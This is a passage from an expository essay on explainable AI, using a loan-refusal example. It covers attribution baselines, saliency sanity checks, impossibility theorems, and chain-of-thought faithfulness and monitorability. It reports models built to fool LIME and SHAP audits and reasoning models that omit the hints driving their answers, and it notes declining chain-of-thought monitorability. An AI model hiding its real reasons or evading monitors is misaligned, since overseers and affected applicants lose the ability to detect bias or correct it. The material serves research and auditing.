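Suppose the lender changes the baseline for Model A to someone with only a late payment, who scores 20. The refused applicant scores 40 points above this baseline. Both people have a late payment, so the late payment gets 0 and the debt gets all 40. Subtracting 40 from 60 gives 20, which is what she would score without the debt. Under Model B, the same baseline gives the late payment 0 and the debt 25, and subtracting 25 from 60 gives 35, which is also right. The subtraction works because the new baseline is the applicant without the debt.

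The same numbers would mislead her about the late payment. If it was really made by someone else with the same name, an attribution of 0 would suggest that correcting the file wouldn't help. But under Model A, the correction would lower her score to 20 and get her the loan. A lender that didn't want to reopen the case could choose this baseline without stating anything false. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that changing the baseline "changes the question being answered".

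Images have no obvious baseline equivalent to a spotless applicant. Integrated gradients often uses a black image, but then every black pixel in the photograph gets an attribution of zero, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested the method on 500 images. The method scored 0.16 with an image of zeros as the baseline, 0.27 with the average colour, and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph (higher is better).

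Scores like these also depend on a baseline, the values used to cover pixels. They typically measure how the network's output changes as a program covers or uncovers the pixels with the highest attributions. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, integrated gradients are among the best methods on one such measure when the baseline is zeros, while plain gradients are among the best when it is random noise.

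### Heatmaps from untrained networks

A heatmap colours the pixels of an image according to their attributions, and people may trust one because it picks out the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps would look any different if the network had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the first. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for its training images. Heatmaps that reflect what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

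The heatmaps from plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, and so did those from GradCAM, a method based on one of the network's last layers. But guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM produced almost the same heatmaps however many layers were random. Their heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several groups of layers. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, so the shape of the object shows up even if the gradients are meaningless.

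*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. A method that fails on one task may therefore be usable on another. Passing is fairly weak evidence, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

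### Hiding a biased rule

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, are unlike any real person, so a model could treat them differently from real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that did this. The models relied entirely on a sensitive fact such as race or gender for real cases, but used a harmless feature for the artificial copies.

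The researchers tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant and community tested, and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first for 84% of the defendants, 100% of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants.

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the models used two harmless features, the trick worked in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. This is because SHAP's attributions must add up to the whole difference from the baseline, which tends to spread them over several features. The models built to fool SHAP also matched the biased rule in only 75% to 91% of test cases, while those built to fool LIME matched it every time.

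To deceive an auditor this way, a dishonest developer has to know which method the auditor will use, since the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But even an honest lender may have little reason to look for an explanation that casts doubt on its own decision. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contrast this with medicine, where the programmer, the doctor and the patient all want the right diagnosis. A bank and an applicant have different interests, and the bank chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings. Raidl and colleagues conclude that outsiders can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the prediction, and that a more sophisticated deception would pass that test. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise argues that an audit based on post-hoc methods can't certify a model as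 fair.

### When methods disagree

Honest users face a different problem when methods disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

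The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But for individual pixels, the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

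Sarpong and Commey reply that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods calculate different things. For Model A, LIME can give the debt a weight of 30 while SHAP gives it 25, and both are right. They want researchers to report the baseline and the other choices behind every attribution. That would resolve many disagreements, but an applicant would still need to know whether her bankruptcy had counted against her. Agreement between methods isn't much reassurance either, since SHAP and integrated gradients both gave 25 and 25 for Model A and for Model B.

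Explanations can also change when the lender changes its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make the same predictions but have different SHAP attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that even changing how developers record a feature, such as grouping ages into bands, can shift SHAP's results.

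*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a limit on global rankings, which order features by their importance across all cases. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, carry much of the same information, so their order of importance may be reversed between equally good models. No ranking of such features can at once match whichever model the lender has trained, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but features that can substitute for each other then tie. The averaged ranking also describes the whole group of models rather than the one that refused the applicant.

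### Why an attribution guarantees so little

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that pairs like models A and B exist whenever the model can be flexible enough. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.

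The problem arises even in a model with a single feature. Suppose a lender scores risk from savings alone, and gives a score of 40 both to the baseline, someone with no savings, and to an applicant with £5,000. Because the scores are the same, completeness requires an attribution of 0. That attribution doesn't show how another £500 in savings would affect the applicant's score. If the score is level however much she saves, the extra money would make no difference. If the score falls to 20 at £3,000 and then climbs steeply, the extra money would raise her risk score. If it rises to 60 and then drops, the extra money would lower it.

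The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, someone can construct a model that has both by adjusting its behaviour further from the applicant, towards the baseline. Neural networks are flexible enough for this. The theorem as stated needs features that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover two yes/no facts, although Models A and B illustrate the same problem.

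Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether more income would raise or lower the score. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model whose score rises with income, and sensitivity the same chance for the least favourable model whose score falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so SHAP can't guarantee anything better.

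This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on the models that developers actually train. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all, then checked the predictions by running the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both predictions were about fairly small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

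### What would make an explanation informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which its authors revised in November 2026, sets a lower bar: an explanation must rule out at least some of the ways the model could behave. The recipient starts with a set of models that the lender might be using. Let P be those that give her the score she received, and E those in P that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

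Pr(E on S ⊊ P on S) > 0

Here S is a random sample of other people, "P on S" is the set of score patterns the models in P could give them, and ⊊ means the first set is strictly smaller than the second.

Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses Model A, Model B or a Model C with the formula 10 + 20L + 30H. All three give her a score of 60. SHAP's attributions for Model C are 20 and 30, so an explanation of 25 and 25 rules it out. This narrows the possible scores for someone with only high debt from 20, 35 or 40 to 20 or 35. The explanation is informative, but the applicant still doesn't know whether paying off her debt would get her the loan. The paper accepts that an informative explanation may not be useful.

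For complex models, common methods fail even this test.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a limit on its slope | Functions with limited slopes that can't change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors rule | Trees of unlimited depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
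| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of unlimited depth and smooth functions | Trees of limited depth |

The negative results follow from how much freedom a complex model has. Someone could give a smooth function any slope right next to the applicant without changing the score of anyone in a finite sample. Even tiny wiggles on an otherwise straight line can make gradients uninformative. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the sample in a tiny region of their own, leaving the applicant's SHAP values unchanged. A tree of limited depth can do this for only so many people. With at most three yes-or-no splits per person, it has at most eight possible outputs, and matching enough people's scores leaves it no freedom.

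SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but knowing what the applicant's own income contributes doesn't tell us what an income £1 higher would contribute. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

These theorems cover only tabular data, and the paper leaves text and images for later work. They also apply a strict standard, that an explanation must rule possibilities out with certainty. The paper leaves open whether a large set of explanations might still make some models very unlikely.

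A lender could make its explanations informative by adding a guarantee about the model. Suppose it tells an applicant that she would have scored 20 with an income of £45,000, and guarantees that the score never changes by more than one point for every £500 of income. She then knows that any income between £40,000 and £50,000 would have kept her under the limit of 30. Without the guarantee, the lender might approve her at £45,000 but still refuse her at £45,100.

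A guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one would also help, because it would mean that no smaller change could reverse the decision. In practice, software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that none is closer.

### From the model to the world

Even an explanation with such a guarantee describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation do not together show how the world works. Tests of accuracy compare the model's predictions with what happened, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Perfect results on both would still not show whether the way the model reaches its predictions matches the process that produces the outcome.

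For example, anyone could read the asthma term in the pneumonia model exactly, but the researchers had to learn from doctors that asthma patients' lower risk came from intensive care. Similarly, high debt might help a lender's model predict default because people often borrow after losing their jobs. An explanation could correctly show that the model relies on debt even if paying it off would do little to help a borrower without a job.

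Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world. But scientists then need evidence from elsewhere, such as an established theory, a comparable system they already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

### How to check an explanation

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of these results and still recommend the methods. SHAP correctly calculates what it is defined to calculate, and the applicant would be mistaken to treat 25 points as the effect of paying off her debt. Fuller reporting could prevent that mistake. SHAP's interaction values are 10 points for each fact and 30 for the pair under Model A, but 25 for each fact and 0 for the pair under Model B. From these, she could work out that paying off the debt would remove 40 points under A and 25 under B. LIME's measure of fit would also provide a warning, because a linear model fits Model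 B exactly but not Model A. Fuller reporting gets harder with more features, since 30 features form 435 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

Even *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* accepts that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, and objects only when people need to rely on them.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and argue, much as Rudin does, that no explanation of a true black box can be known to be completely faithful. But narrower claims are easier to check. For example, the lender can run the model once with the applicant's debt removed to see whether she would score 20.

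The same test works for other explanations. Someone uses the explanation to predict what the model will do with particular inputs, runs the model on those inputs, and counts the wrong predictions. The inputs should resemble real applicants, since Slack and colleagues' models behaved differently on artificial ones, and they should cover the changes the recipient might make. Someone other than the lender should choose the inputs.

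Broader claims take more runs to test. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can change the output by more than 1%. If the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

Researchers can run similar tests inside a network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 features of a language model with the effect of adjusting each feature. The attributions correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 to 0.28, but had no reliable relationship with its direction. They might help a researcher shortlist influential features, but she would have to adjust each one to find out which way it pushed the output.

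If the lender ran the model again without the refused applicant's debt, she could see from the new score how the debt had affected her result and would not need the SHAP attribution. She would still have to trust that the lender had run the same model that refused her, so an auditor should also check that the model reproduces the lender's past decisions.

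## Whether written reasoning and internal traces record the real path

Researchers can also check a language model's chain of thought by running the model again with one fact in the prompt changed. If the change alters the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the changed fact.

### The hint experiment

Suppose a language model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. Researchers ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, so the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If it gives only chemical reasons for C, it has left out what probably changed the answer.

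Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Models tended to choose A for the new question and wrote explanations that never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

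Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also varied with the hint:

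| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's second procedure, which accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3% for the professor hint. The main judge, which checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often only in passing. A loan applicant whose neighbourhood came up once in a page of reasoning would likewise have trouble telling that it had decided her case. Differences like this may partly explain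 why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and only 39% in the Anthropic study, although Young's hints were also more blatant and the model may have changed in between.

The models' final answers mentioned the hint much less often than their reasoning did. A rough keyword count found some reference to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender that used such a model to write its refusal letters could therefore send letters that omitted a reason the model had given in its reasoning.

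### Changing the reasoning itself

The hint experiment can catch an omission, but it doesn't show whether a model used the reasons it did write down. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the written reasoning. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It wrote that 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2% and chose that answer. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It worked out 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%, so its answer depended on what it had written.

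In another test, they cut the chain of thought short and asked for an answer at once. Their measure of how much the model relied on the text was roughly

average, over all the places to cut, of (1 − share of answers that already match the final one)

A model scores 0 if it gives the same answer however early the researchers cut off its written reasoning. The tested model scored 0.44 on algebra problems but only 0.02 on easy school science questions, which it could evidently have answered without writing anything. It scored 0.26 on a set of logic puzzles, although chain of thought made it only one percentage point more accurate, so a model can rely on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

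Two further tests checked whether the chain of thought helped for some reason other than the meaning of its words. The first replaced it with a row of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation, and accuracy was no better than with no chain of thought. In the second, another model reworded the text, in case the phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy barely changed. In 2023, then, the benefit seemed to come from the ordinary meaning of the words. But larger models already relied less on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion.

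A model that doesn't use its written reasoning to reach its answer may still have taken the steps that reasoning describes. It could have worked out 7.2% internally and then written an accurate account of how it did so. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to find out what the model did internally, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but couldn't establish that a chain of thought was faithful.

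Researchers can interfere in more elaborate ways with reasoning models, which can write thousands of words before they answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted misleading steps into the models' reasoning, some continuing the previous line of thought and others backtracking from it. It then checked whether the model openly corrected the inserted step or followed it. The study also added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer to the end of the reasoning, to see whether the model's final answer agreed with it. If a lender's model wrote "approve" at the end of its reasoning and then refused the loan, even a perfect record of the reasoning would be a poor guide to the decision.

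### Incomplete but informative

Defenders of chain of thought reply that the hint experiment is a harsh test. A model can copy a professor's answer in one pass through the network, without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues expect the chain of thought to be most informative on tasks that a model can't do without one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025 by giving models hints they had to work out before using. When a model couldn't use the hint without writing out the work, its chain of thought nearly always showed that it had used the hint.

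A model's written reasoning can help even when it is incomplete. If a lender's model writes that a payment due on 3 May arrived on 5 March and was therefore late, the refused applicant can point out the mistake. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more about misbehaviour than its actions and answers alone, and that the reasoning is more informative when models think for longer.

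However, written reasoning can be necessary for a calculation without revealing what influenced the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave its answer, and treats necessity as a matter of degree. Suppose a language model has to write out three years of bank balances to estimate an applicant's income. Changing a balance would change the estimate, so the model does use the text. But perhaps the applicant's foreign name made the model treat her irregular deposits as gifts from relatives instead of wages. Every line of arithmetic would be correct and necessary, but the applicant could read all of it without learning that her name had influenced the estimate.

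This makes METR's result less reassuring, because the model in that case had to work through the hint. A prejudice can influence an answer without being worked through, so there is less reason to expect it to appear in the written reasoning.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The argument from necessity also covers fewer tasks as models improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by OpenAI, found that models reason better without written steps if their pretraining (the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text) has gone better. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity:

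perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens. In the phrase "So long and thanks for all the", for example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" had 0.77, so the perplexity of those two tokens is (0.44 × 0.77)^(−1/2), or about 1.7, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor.

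Lower perplexity generally makes models more capable, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning readable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity have less monitorable reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. The evidence is correlational, but a causal link is plausible because a network that predicts text better may also get more done in each pass.

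Changes in a model's design can add to the effect. A standard transformer can't send a result from a late layer back to its first layer without writing it down, and the argument that written reasoning is necessary depends on that limit. A looped transformer runs each token through the same layers several times, so it can reuse a late result without writing it as text. According to reports that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. When the model came out, researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it could apparently solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (TNW, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

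Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support Greenblatt's impression. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models that AISI tested had managed only problems estimated to take about six minutes. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people follow what models are doing are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

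Lending differs from competition mathematics, and a model may need written notes to read a long file even if it doesn't need them for the calculation. But a lender can no longer assume that its model needed to write out its reasons just because the case would have taken a loan officer half an hour. The model may still have written down what it did. To show this, the lender would need evidence from its own model on similar cases, because results from 2023 or 2025 are a poor substitute.

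Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, although 凤凰网科技 reports that they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. But a lender could tell its model never to mention neighbourhoods. The applicant would then get reasoning that left out her neighbourhood, whether or not it had affected the decision.

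### Asking a model how it did something

People often ask a language model to explain an answer it has already given. Unlike reasoning written beforehand, this explanation can't have helped to produce the answer, so there is no point in cutting it short or adding a mistake to see whether the answer changes.

Lindsey and colleagues compared such an explanation with the network's activity. Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separately computed last digit. When they asked how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph showed no sign of that method.

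The model had learned from human writing how people explain addition, and it had separately developed its own way of adding. Nothing in its training required the two to match, so its reply wasn't a lie in any ordinary sense. A lender that asked its model why it had refused someone a loan would face the same problem. The model has learned from many letters and articles what reasons for refusing a loan sound like, so it could give a convincing one even if it had based the refusal on something else.

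It would be a mistake to conclude from this case that chains of thought are false. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it might well have used those steps. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a chain of thought that misrepresented how the model got its answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku two problems:

- **Five times the square root of 0.64, rounded down.** The model wrote that the root was 0.8 and answered 4. The graph showed it computing the root from the 0.64.
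- **Five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down.** The model had no way to compute this cosine. The user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and answered 4. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4.

In both cases the written reasoning goes from 0.8 to 4, but only the first is a genuine calculation. Changing the 0.8 in the text might well have changed both answers, so both could have passed that kind of test. The researchers had to look inside the network to find out where the 0.8 came from.

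### How much an internal trace leaves out

Internal traces can therefore correct a model's own account, but they gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Anthropic adds that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. A loan file may contain thousands of words, and Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen.

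The error nodes, which stand for whatever the labelled features missed, matter most for someone who suspects discrimination. Suppose an attribution graph for the refused applicant shows a total input of 10 to the feature that leads to "refuse":

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Features for the late payment | 4 |
| Features for high debt | 3 |
| Error nodes | 3 |

If part of the 3 from the error nodes came from her neighbourhood, the graph would include that effect without showing its source. Neither her lawyer nor the lender could rule out discrimination.

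The original graphs took the attention patterns as given, so they might also show that information from the line with her address reached the decision without showing why the network drew on that line. The later method from Kamath and colleagues partly fills this gap. A graph can also be wrong about the original network, as the mismatch in one of the 36 + 59 tests suggested.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised a more basic doubt about sparse autoencoders, one of the methods for finding features. The team compared them with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the raw activations to detect one property that researchers have chosen in advance. The probes did better, especially on messages unlike those in their training data. Some of the relevant information was in the activations but hard to recover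 from the features. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still thought they could help researchers find things they hadn't known to look for.

This weakens the claim that the features are the network's own concepts, which must be true if they are to serve as a list of labelled causes. It is weaker evidence against graphs that researchers have checked by intervening. The swap from Texas to California changed the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and the failure of a harm detector gives no reason to doubt that result. It is still uncertain how many of the causes such a graph finds.

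By late 2026, developers had begun to use linear probes in some products and more ambitious methods, such as natural language autoencoders, experimentally in audits. None of these methods is mature enough yet to make up for written reasoning that has become less informative. Even so, draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chains of thought.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

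Lanham and colleagues had no known path to compare the written reasoning with. Researchers could supply one by training a language model to follow a chosen rule. For example, they could train it to apply Model A but also refuse everyone from one neighbourhood, then change addresses to confirm that it does. They would also train a second model without the neighbourhood rule, and count it as an error if an explanation attributed the rule to that model.

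Four teams would then study the same decisions. One would see only the files and the outcomes. The others would also see the chain of thought, the model's explanations on request, or an internal trace. Each team would predict what the model would decide if particular facts in a file changed. The value of each record would be

share of predictions right with the record − share right without it

If the first team got 70% right and the team with the chains of thought got 85%, the chains of thought would have raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The researchers should repeat this with harder rules, up to ones the model can't apply without writing. That would show whether chains of thought become more reliable once the model needs them, as Korbak and colleagues predict.

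A rule that researchers have deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one it picked up from ordinary data. They would therefore have to test ordinary models as well, by altering the same step in the text and in the network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) goes some way towards this. It corrupts written steps at different positions, removes everything after them, and examines the network's internal states as well as its answers. It uses only problems that the model originally got right, so it can't show whether the reasoning behind a wrong answer is equally faithful. For a loan decision, the results might look like this:

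| Altering the written step changes the decision | Altering the matching feature changes the decision | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model used the step, and the text and the trace both record it |
| No | Yes | The model used the step but didn't need to write it down |
| Yes | No | The model used the text, and the trace has missed how |
| No | No | The step made no difference, or another route made up for it |

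The last row needs careful interpretation because networks often have more than one route to an answer, as Claude did in getting from Dallas to Austin. Researchers would have to block the routes at the same time to tell the two possibilities apart.

Altering recorded steps can't reveal a cause that is missing from both the written reasoning and the internal trace. To find one, someone has to change facts that neither record mentions. Suppose a lender reran 1,000 files with only the neighbourhood changed, and 80 decisions came out differently. If the original reasoning mentioned the neighbourhood in 20 of those 80 cases, the disclosure rate would be 25%, the same as the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used. The lender could run this test today without access to the network's internals, provided it ran each file several times to separate real changes from chance.

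## Whether readable models perform worse

If a lender could switch to a readable model without making worse decisions, it would have little need for post-hoc explanations or internal traces. Many researchers think its decisions would get worse. DARPA's programme assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, and developers often treat this as fact.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, limit the claim to some real-world tasks, where improving a model's performance would necessarily make it less explainable. Rudin argues that readable models do as well as black boxes in most real applications. Both could be right, since the first claim might apply to translating text and recognising images, while most of Rudin's examples are predictions from tables of facts about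 people.

### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's general argument takes its name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Very different models can likewise fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f that does nearly as well as the best one:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

Here ε is a loss of accuracy too small to matter to the lender. Rudin argues that this set usually includes at least one simple model, which the lender can use.

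Suppose that 27.5% of borrowers with exactly one mark default. Model A predicts a 20% default rate for them, which is 7.5 points too low, and Model B predicts 35%, which is 7.5 points too high. The lender has no reason in its data to prefer A, so it might as well use B, which is easier to read. But if the true rate is 20%, B's prediction is 15 points too high, and a lender using B would refuse all these borrowers even though their risk is under the limit.

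Even then, a simple model might be good enough. LIME's formula for Model A, 2.5 + 25L + 25H, is always off by 7.5 points, but a lender with a limit of 30 would approve and refuse the same people using either one. The errors would matter only if the lender also used the scores for something else, such as setting interest rates.

The argument is most plausible when outcomes are hard to predict. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on later events such as illness or redundancy. Even the best model will make many mistakes, and the differences between good models will be small. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found large and varied Rashomon sets in practice. But a large set could consist entirely of complicated models.

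Readable models seem likely to perform worse on images and language. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features for these tasks by hand, and that networks which learned their own features then did far better. The networks seem to rely on "hidden patterns", complex combinations of inputs that predict the outcome but are hard to describe. If simple models could use the same patterns, someone would probably have built one that does by now.

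Rudin suspects that many supposed hidden patterns are accidents of the training data. She also thinks experts can improve a simple model by giving it better features. A lender might replace three years of daily balances with the number of months in which the applicant was overdrawn. Nobody knows how to do the same for the pixels of a photograph, and even for loans, designing good features takes time and skill.

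### Additive models on tabular data

The early evidence on tabular data consisted mostly of individual cases, such as the short rule list that was about as accurate as COMPAS. That comparison is limited because COMPAS is one commercial product, and other black boxes might be better. Readable models may also be no easier for people to understand. A 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in two areas of public policy found that people could understand black-box models about as well as readable ones.

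Larger benchmarks now compare many methods on the same datasets. *TabArena* (2025) included the explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model of the kind Caruana's team applied to pneumonia. One of its rivals was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The benchmark rates methods with Elo, a system from chess in which the expected chance that the higher-rated method wins a comparison is

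1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

When both methods were tuned and averaged over several versions, the additive model was rated 1292 and LightGBM 1532. The 240-point gap means LightGBM should beat the additive model about 80% of the time.

A narrow win raises a method's Elo rating as much as a large one, so *TabArena* also reports the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method on each dataset. This was 14.4% for the additive model and 8.3% for LightGBM, which implies that the additive model's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. If LightGBM misjudged 200 of every 1,000 loan applicants, a model with 7% higher error would misjudge 214. Many lenders might accept those 14 extra errors in return for a model they can read and correct.

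Since then, the most accurate methods have improved. A tabular foundation model is a large network already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a lender's past loans and a new application, it predicts the outcome without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the *TabArena* rankings with these models included. The top one, Kumo-Tabular, was rated 1957, against 1411 for LightGBM. LightGBM's average shortfall from the best method had doubled to 17.1%, mainly because its competitors had improved.

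Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets. Its 41 methods include linear models but not the explainable boosting machine, which is harder to read than they are and more flexible. The last column below is a rough estimate from the published averages.

| Datasets | Simpler method | Rival | Elo gap | Extra error of simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
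| TabArena, 2025 | Explainable boosting machine | LightGBM | 240 | 7% |
| TabArena, 2026 | LightGBM | Kumo-Tabular | 547 | 15% |
| BeyondArena, predicting categories | Linear model | LightGBM | 194 | 14% |
| BeyondArena, predicting categories | Linear model | Kumo-Tabular | 457 | 31% |
| BeyondArena, predicting numbers | Linear model | Kumo-Tabular | 704 | 28% |

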